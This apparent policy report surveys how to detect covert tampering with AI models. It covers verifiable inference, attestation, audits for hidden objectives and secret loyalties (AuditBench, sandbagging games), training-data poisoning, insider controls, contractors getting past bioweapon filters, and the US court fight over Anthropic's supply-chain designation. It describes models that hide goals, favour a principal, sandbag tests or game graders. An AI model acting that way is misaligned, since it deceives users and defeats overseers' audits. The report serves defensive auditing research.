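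According to the summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. If the protection reduces throughput by 1 to 3%, the slowdown is not a convincing reason to withhold it. Operators may instead withhold it because they often edit their prompts, filters and routers and would have to log each change publicly.

### Linking an audit result to a model

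*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to confirm that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested. The vendor loads its encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment, and the auditor loads its encrypted questions. Neither sees the other's material, so the vendor can't train its model to pass that test. The protected software runs the audit, signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

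When someone later uses the model, another protected environment loads it and stops if its hash does not match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. A voter could use this statement to check that an answer about the bridge came from the model that passed the audit in May. If the answer was badly slanted, the voter could take the statement to a regulator.

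The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors at Amazon. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches its price for the same kind of processor without the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest it could be much lower.

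The design allows a vendor to serve the full model after an audit of a compressed copy. Signed records can show that the vendor made the copy from the full model, but not that the two give the same answers. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. If the audit used a neutral system prompt and the public service uses a different one, the audit result does not apply to the service, so the signed statement should include the prompt's hash.

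### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor can also check a service without special hardware by regenerating some of its answers. For each sampled conversation, the operator hands over the full input and the random numbers used to choose among possible words. The auditor runs the declared model with the declared prompt on independent hardware and compares the results with the original answers.

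The auditor samples real conversations, so does not need to imitate undecided voters. In the earlier bridge example, someone altered 20,000 of 200,000 answers. A random sample of 29 conversations has a 95% chance of including an altered one, even if every altered answer went to undecided voters. Rerunning that conversation would expose the alteration if the operator had used another model or added an undisclosed instruction. Rerunning one conversation in a hundred adds only about 1% to the computation, but the auditor has to read what users wrote, which requires the users' consent or strong privacy protection.

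Rerunning a model honestly does not always reproduce the same output. As in training, the order in which a processor adds rounded numbers can change the result. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a correct computation may not match bit for bit on other hardware. This is a serious problem for services that compare independent reruns and treat any difference as a sign that someone is wrong, such as the one described in *EigenAI* (2026).

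Auditors can avoid most mismatches by copying the operator's setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results on separate machines with the same type of GPU, software, number format and division of the model among processors. Major updates to a software library changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%. An auditor who cannot copy the setup has to accept small differences, which makes a small dishonest change harder to detect.

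The auditor also needs the weights, so the vendor of a closed model would have to trust the auditor with its most valuable file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a vendor show that a particular answer came from its weights without revealing them. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer, it produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment.

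Checking a long computation can take far less work than repeating it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a vendor states that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

If each matrix has 6,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 216 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the test takes 108 million. When the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, a wrong *C* passes less than once in a billion tries. The vendor has to commit to all three matrices before it learns *r*, because otherwise it could choose a wrong *C* that passes. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the checker never sees the matrices.

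These proofs have improved quickly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as much work as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

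Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve works on stretches of at most 1,024 tokens. The hidden text in requests to Grok 4.7 is about 1,240 tokens, so it would probably be too long even without the user's question. By default, one proof covers only the token that follows the stretch, though an optional setting checks a whole reply less strictly. Solberg, who developed a rival system, also reports that FlashProve does not check the random choice among possible words.

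Solberg's system, Sable, proves a complete reply, including the random choices, for requests of up to 16,384 tokens. The largest models tested have about 32 billion weights. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. For a request of 4,096 tokens, it costs 6.4 cents and is large, at about 135 megabytes. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would eventually leak secret weights, so the system is suitable only for open models.

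Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is not exactly repeatable. For one model, Sable's whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. Unless the vendor served the whole-number version, users would get proofs about a slightly different model from the one they were using.

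*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, avoids that substitution by checking random parts of the ordinary computation. Its commitment also covers hidden system prompts, which makes it especially relevant to changes like those at xAI. But producing a proof took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song says the method is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. That is a serious gap for an auditor looking for a slant, because a few words can change what an answer recommends.

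| Method | Size of model tested | Extra computing cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion weights | 1.5 to 3% lower throughput | The chip makers |
| Attestable audit prototype (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the price | Amazon's hardware |
| Rerunning 1% of answers | Any the auditor can run | About 1% | The auditor |
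| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times per GPU | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | The mathematics and the checking software |

An operator could reduce the computation needed by proving only answers that an auditor picks at random after the service has sent them. At FlashProve's usual rate, proving one answer in a hundred would add about 72% to the service's computation. Attested hardware adds far less, but users or auditors have to trust the chip makers.

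### What a valid attestation establishes

Suppose the bridge chatbot attests its weights and its prompt, and users' devices check both against a public log. If someone adds a line favouring yes, the prompt's hash no longer matches the logged one, and the devices stop sending questions until the operator logs the new version. A separate version for undecided voters would also have to be in the log. If xAI had attested Grok's instructions, outsiders could have checked whether the prompts it published were the ones in use. But somebody has to read the log, and if the prompt is secret, they can see only that it changed.

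A router, a filter or a search tool can still change the answer while the attested parts stay the same. Fable 5's hidden safeguard is an example, because a classifier outside the model triggered it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from that case that companies should take guarantees about the running service as seriously as their published rules for how a model should behave. An operator could measure its routers and filters too. Search results are harder to measure, because they change daily and come from outsiders. The operator could sign a record of the passages used for each answer, which would preserve the evidence but not show that the selection was fair. Song's proofs also do not cover whether the information outside tools return is true.

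With attested hardware, users rely on the chip maker's word instead of the operator's, but the chip maker could sign false reports or be forced to by a government. Such hardware also has published weaknesses, including one in Intel's technology and one in AMD's that Google Cloud listed in 2026. Requiring reports from two independent manufacturers, as Apple does for some components, forces an attacker to compromise both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several kinds of hardware so that people can choose which report to believe, but then breaking any one of them is enough to leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

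Attestation is probably most useful against insiders and hosting companies. The employee who added a line to Grok's instructions in February 2025 would have had to make the change through a logged release, and a host could not swap the vendor's model unnoticed. If the vendor trains a slant into the model before anyone measures it, the model will still pass all these checks, just as a rigged Crypto AG machine would have passed a test that it was a genuine Crypto AG product.

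## Audits with access to weights, data and change records

If a vendor trained a slant into a model before anyone measured the model, an auditor can find it only by examining the model and how it was made. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while an inside-access audit also uses the weights, the training data or the vendor's records of changes. Researchers can measure how well each kind works by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it.

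### The search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of scoring well with the automated graders that developers use in training, even where those graders reward the wrong behaviour. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three could study the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

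The three teams with inside access found the objective, using evidence from the model's odd answers, its internal activity and the training data. The fourth team, working without it, did not. This suggests that inside access helps, but the experiment had only four teams. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

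People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore repeated it with AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity, and a search of the training data by meaning. In one run, an agent guessed from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

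### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed when asked. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

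The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the audited model continue raw text or write the user's next message, and none needed the weights. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity helped the agent on some models but made it less successful on others.

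This result seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which the team without inside access failed, but none of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data. The best tools require more control over the model's input than many chatbot services give customers, so even a black-box audit of a hosted model may need the operator's help.

One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally, which resembles a slant aimed only at undecided voters. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Before a referendum, an auditor could have a chatbot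 write users' messages in the same way and see which kinds of voter it invents.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group would resemble a model that a real vendor or state had tampered with.

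AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent vendor, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Its auditors received five models and had to say which ones were concealing their abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours with the models' answers and internal activity, they had classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were concealing their abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half.

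Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. False accusations would matter a great deal in politics, because a wrong report that a chatbot was secretly campaigning for the bridge could itself change votes.

It is also uncertain how well results from research models apply to commercial ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many test models lost some ordinary abilities when researchers planted a behaviour in them, which affected how well some tools that examine a model's internals could recover that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. This second concern matters less here than in most safety research, because covert tampering is by definition deliberate.

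### Training data

An auditor with the training data can look for the cause of a slant as well as its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) describes searching the data by keyword or meaning, and grouping similar documents so that unusual clusters stand out. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) points out that methods for identifying suspicious training examples assume access to the data. A customer who has downloaded only the weights therefore can't use these methods.

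Reading a random sample is much less effective than searching. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the simple backdoors in the 2025 study by Anthropic and its partners took only 250 planted documents. If 250 of a billion documents were planted, an auditor would have to read about 12 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing one, and would then have to recognise it. Searching for every document that mentions the bridge's builders takes far less reading, but the auditor has to suspect the builders first.

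An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a review of this kind, in which the company checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its published rules for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later rerun on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. These results are reassuring about common problems but are weak evidence against tampering with a few hundred documents, which a sample would probably miss.

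*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits of research models with narrow secret loyalties found little unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and that inspecting the training data worked better.

The vendor also has to hand over all the data it used. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what went into each model and where it came from. If the vendor published a hash of that record when training began, it could not remove incriminating documents before an audit without auditors noticing. But a dishonest vendor could leave data out of the record from the start.

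### Internal activity and earlier versions

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each stage. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into components that people can often label by subject. One model in AuditBench was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The auditing agent detected this in only one of 16 runs through conversation alone. When it used a sparse autoencoder, components labelled as concerning AI governance led it to ask about specific laws, and it detected the hostility in eight runs. With each of two prompting tools, it did so in 15.

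Agents did not always make use of such clues. When they audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool showed them components related to the format of programming competitions, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Secret loyalties may be easier to look for than other hidden aims because they favour a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says this gives defenders a place to start. An auditor could list plausible principals and check whether the model's internal activity treats any of them differently from similar people or organisations. In the bridge example, the auditor would ask the model identical questions about the builder and its rival. A difference in internal activity would justify further investigation but would not prove a secret loyalty, since a model trained on more text about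 one company will also process its name differently.

These tools have had modest practical benefit so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, do not clearly help auditing agents. Anthropic nevertheless uses interpretability in its own assessments and says all its recent system cards include evidence from it.

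Comparing two versions of a model looks more promising for detecting tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and others, in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. If somebody had retrained the bridge chatbot between May and June, a comparison might reveal that the training concerned the bridge, without the auditor having to guess it.

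However, narrow extra training leaves unusually readable traces, and a slant that a model learned gradually along with everything else might be harder to see. The vendor must also have kept a version from before the tampering.

Some auditors may also get permission to retrain a copy of the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a small part of a model using a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other kinds of audit.

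### Who can change the model, and who would know

Searching a model can reveal tampering but not who was responsible. Evidence of that is in the vendor's records and its staff's memories. The controls below can preserve this evidence, and some can also prevent tampering, but each restrains only some of the people who might be involved.

| Control | Mainly restrains | How collusion could defeat it | How a state could defeat it |
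|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | A lone insider | The second person knowingly approves the change | Orders the company to approve it |
| Tamper-evident change log | Anyone who wants to erase a change later | Those who make the change and those who keep the log agree on a false entry | Forbids the company to show auditors certain entries |
| Limits that bind executives | The vendor's leaders | Executives win over the staff who enforce the limits | Compels the whole company, or owns it |
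| Protection for whistleblowers | The vendor and its leaders | Everyone who knows has a reason to keep quiet | Makes disclosure a crime |
| Auditors with their own tools | The vendor | The auditor protects a valuable client | Restricts what the auditor may see or publish |

A two-person approval rule works only if nobody can bypass it, as someone did at xAI in May 2025, and if the approvals come from two different people. The LiteLLM attacker satisfied a two-engineer rule by using two stolen accounts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. System prompts, routers and filters need the same protections, since an insider can change them much faster than they can change a model's training.

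A tamper-evident change log works like Apple's public log of releases, except that its entries can stay private. Someone outside the company must still hold a recent hash of the whole log, or its keepers could rewrite it unnoticed. With such a log, the LiteLLM attacker could not have deleted the records of the release runs without leaving a visible gap.

Anthropic intends to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. The company has also begun signing all the text its models exchange internally, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault.

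Anthropic's existing monitoring missed at least one case of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026 and the company closed it the same day. The contractors used the models but did not take any weights, so this was not tampering.

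### Executives and whistleblowers

Controls on ordinary staff do little if a company's leaders order the tampering. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that AI companies restrict all employees who might get around the rules for using powerful models, "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation concerns catastrophic harm and applies once models can take over most AI research. Anthropic presents it as a goal for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to this goal alone.

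Somebody inside the company has to enforce such a limit, and executives usually decide who is promoted or fired. Crypto AG fired its head of research after he repaired Syria's machines. A limit on the chief executive is more credible if the people enforcing it answer to the board or an outside body. If the principal owns the company, the board offers no protection.

Whistleblowers can expose leaders whom internal rules do not restrain. They also make collusion riskier, because every additional participant might talk. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report violations anonymously and to more than one person, and the company promises not to retaliate. Its agreements with employees must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the full version of the company's regular risk reports, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

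The internal reporting process covers violations of the policy, which deals only with catastrophic risks. An engineer who found an instruction to favour the bridge might have to report it another way.

A report also has to reach someone who can check it. The Swiss police had an insider's account of Crypto AG in 1977, but the army's experts still could not confirm the tampering six years later. To check a report about an AI company today, an investigator would need the power to obtain the training data and the change log before anybody could alter them.

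### Independent auditors and their tools

Many of the newest audits use AI agents. If the agent comes from the company under suspicion, the same person could have tampered with both the agent and the chatbot being audited, and the agent might then overlook the behaviour it was supposed to find. AuditBench used one of Anthropic's models as its investigator, which was reasonable for an experiment on models derived from Meta's Llama, but an auditor of Claude would do better to use agents from several vendors.

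Monitoring after release can catch customers who misuse a model for propaganda, but it too offers little protection against someone at the vendor who controls both the model and the monitoring. In its framework, OpenAI counts election interference among the risks of harmful manipulation. It describes its approach to these risks as "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

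Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews the company's risk reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. The reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic must obtain such a review if a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. It can also request a review of any risk report, but that review may stay private.

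METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is good evidence of independence, although the review covered automated research, not tampering.

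These reviewers mainly assess what the vendor has written, and they may ask follow-up questions. To look for a secret slant, they would also need to examine the weights, data and logs. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access and plans to publish a proposal on the evaluators' funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026.

Tampering ordered by a government is the hardest case for audits. Anthropic's policy lets the company withhold information from reviewers where the law requires it, and reviewers are not allowed to disclose matters of national security. If a government secretly ordered a change to a model, both rules could keep the public from learning about it. The company promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public reports, so outsiders would at least know where to ask.

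Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test the security of AI companies, and private security firms to try to poison leading models. These exercises could show how often tampering is detected, which real incidents cannot. But an agency that tests a vendor's defences also learns where they are weak, and the agencies behind Crypto AG used their knowledge of weaknesses in its machines to read foreign governments' messages. A foreign customer would have more reason to trust an audit by experts from several countries, since no single government could silence them all. One government could still order the vendor to shut them out, however.

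## Law and procurement when a supplier can change the model

A buyer that cannot audit its supplier can stop buying from it. In 2026 the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) went further and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two courts had to decide whether a vendor's power over its own model counts as such a risk, and they reached opposite results under different statutes. Neither court found covert tampering, and the dispute was about usage limits that Anthropic had openly written into its terms.

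### From a contract dispute to an exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of the department's use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions caused no trouble at first. The department cleared Anthropic for classified work after an 18-month review and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

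That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. It refused for the last time on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally excluded the company under two statutes.

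In a four-page memorandum giving the reasons, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Leaving aside the claim of hostility, most customers of most AI vendors are in the same position.

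### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry exposed military systems to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of December 2018, which followed two years of alarm about Kaspersky and Huawei.

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software. Such software can read nearly every file on a computer, and its maker can change what it does at any time through frequent updates. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. It cited the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence, as well as Russian laws that could force the company to cooperate. Kaspersky denied any improper ties. Congress then banned its products from federal systems, and in August 2018 it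 restricted federal purchases of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese network supplier. Congress had to pass a separate law for each measure, whereas section 4713 gave agency heads a standing power to exclude suppliers.

Britain first tried inspection, and from 2010 a centre in Banbury, funded by Huawei and supervised by British officials, examined the company's products. Its oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks. In 2019 the board described serious engineering defects, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Even a well-funded inspection therefore struggled to show which version was running, and the flaws it found were little help in judging intent.

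The two American definitions look similar, but a few words made a large difference in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a product or its information |
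| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Which court decided | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which alone may review such exclusions |

Under either statute, the head of the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires consultation with procurement officials and notice to Congress. Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent.

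### What Anthropic could reach

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on section 3252 on 27 August 2026. The government did not rebut the evidence about Anthropic's access. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the department or its main contractor, and after that it could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A filter in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them and the filter could not block anything. The disputed limits on use were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

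A deployed model also did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, and the department and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

The government abandoned its argument about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a lack of trust, citing Anthropic's increasingly hostile statements in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and set the designation aside. She also found the government's stated fears hard to reconcile with its conduct. On 4 March, the day after the formal exclusion, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here".

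Lin noted that the department had not explained why its own tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. The department could reasonably have argued that tests can miss them, since even the best tools in AuditBench often missed planted behaviour. But that evidence applies to models from any vendor, so it does not justify singling out Anthropic.

The finding about access also covers only models deployed in national security systems. Anthropic runs its commercial service itself and can change the prompts and filters there. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a more suitable version.

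### The appeals court and the next version

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic had told the department it did not object to that use.

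Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the news site Bot Mutiny.

This reasoning is technically sound. A vendor that cannot change a deployed model can still train a slant into its successor, and customers who want the improvements have to accept it. Crypto AG's owners used repairs in much the same way. However, every vendor has this power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Switching vendors therefore reduces the risk only if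 the new vendor is more trustworthy.

The majority also held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, most AI vendors would seem to meet the definition, since nearly all train their models to refuse some requests.

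The two courts also disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority relied on timing, because Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and the department acted only when the company rejected a contract term. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252.

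### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the definition as a whole and argued that "manipulate" covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", because it follows words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress had meant the definition to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

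Henderson's test is close to the definition of covert tampering. It would cover a slant secretly trained into a model and exclude a published limit on use. An agency would not need the proof of past sabotage that Crypto AG's customers lacked, because the statute concerns the risk that somebody *may* act, but it would still need some reason to suspect deception.

The majority's reading makes the label less informative, since other customers cannot tell whether the agency suspects a hidden change or objects to a contract term. The government had said it worried about "undisclosed guardrails" in Claude, according to Lawfare, a legal news site, but this reading may encourage vendors to hide their limits. A vendor that writes its limits into a contract now risks exclusion, and it might avoid the argument by quietly training the same refusals into its model instead.

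On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements point to different threats. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

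### What general law requires

The power to exclude a supplier helps a government that already distrusts that supplier. Other customers, and governments that do not yet suspect a supplier, depend on general duties to disclose changes or submit to audits. The main AI laws impose few such duties that would expose a secret slant in a model.

| Law | Must the vendor disclose a changed prompt? | Must it prove which version is running? | Must an independent auditor look for a hidden loyalty? |
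|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not to users; regulators can demand information | No | No, but regulators can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| US federal neutrality rules | Disclosing the prompt is one way to comply | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | Probably not | Annual audits from 2028, but probably not for this |

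The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator does not always have to prove intent, because the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. But the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that gives undecided voters true but selective facts about a bridge might not meet all these conditions, and it is unclear whether a few hundred changed votes would count as significant harm.

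The Act also classes systems intended to influence a referendum as high-risk. These must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, including by poisoning their training data. This requirement does not cover tampering by the provider, which is not an unauthorised third party. The classification also depends on what the provider says the system is for, and a provider that secretly slants a general chatbot will not declare that purpose. Even when a provider does declare it, the provider would normally assess the system itself, with no outside examiner. These duties start only in December 2027, after an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them.

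Vendors of the most capable general-purpose models already have to evaluate them, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps vendors comply lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess and often calls for outside evaluators. Those evaluators would mainly measure what a model could do if someone misused it. Such tests are useful but could miss tampering, because a model that is poor at persuasion in general can still favour one builder.

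The US neutrality rules come closest to addressing a model altered to persuade its users. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not intentionally built in partisan or ideological judgments, unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them. The order therefore treats open slants differently from hidden ones. However, vendors can comply by disclosing documents they write themselves, such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies may also make exceptions for national security systems. A preference for one bridge builder might fall outside the rules because it might be neither partisan nor ideological. The order does provide for contracts under which the vendor pays to remove its model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the contract.

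California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. This requirement is relevant to an insider who retrains a model without permission, but not to a change that the company's leaders approve. The law concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people, so its reporting duties and whistleblower protections would rarely apply to political persuasion. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but adding a line to a prompt would hardly count as a substantial modification.

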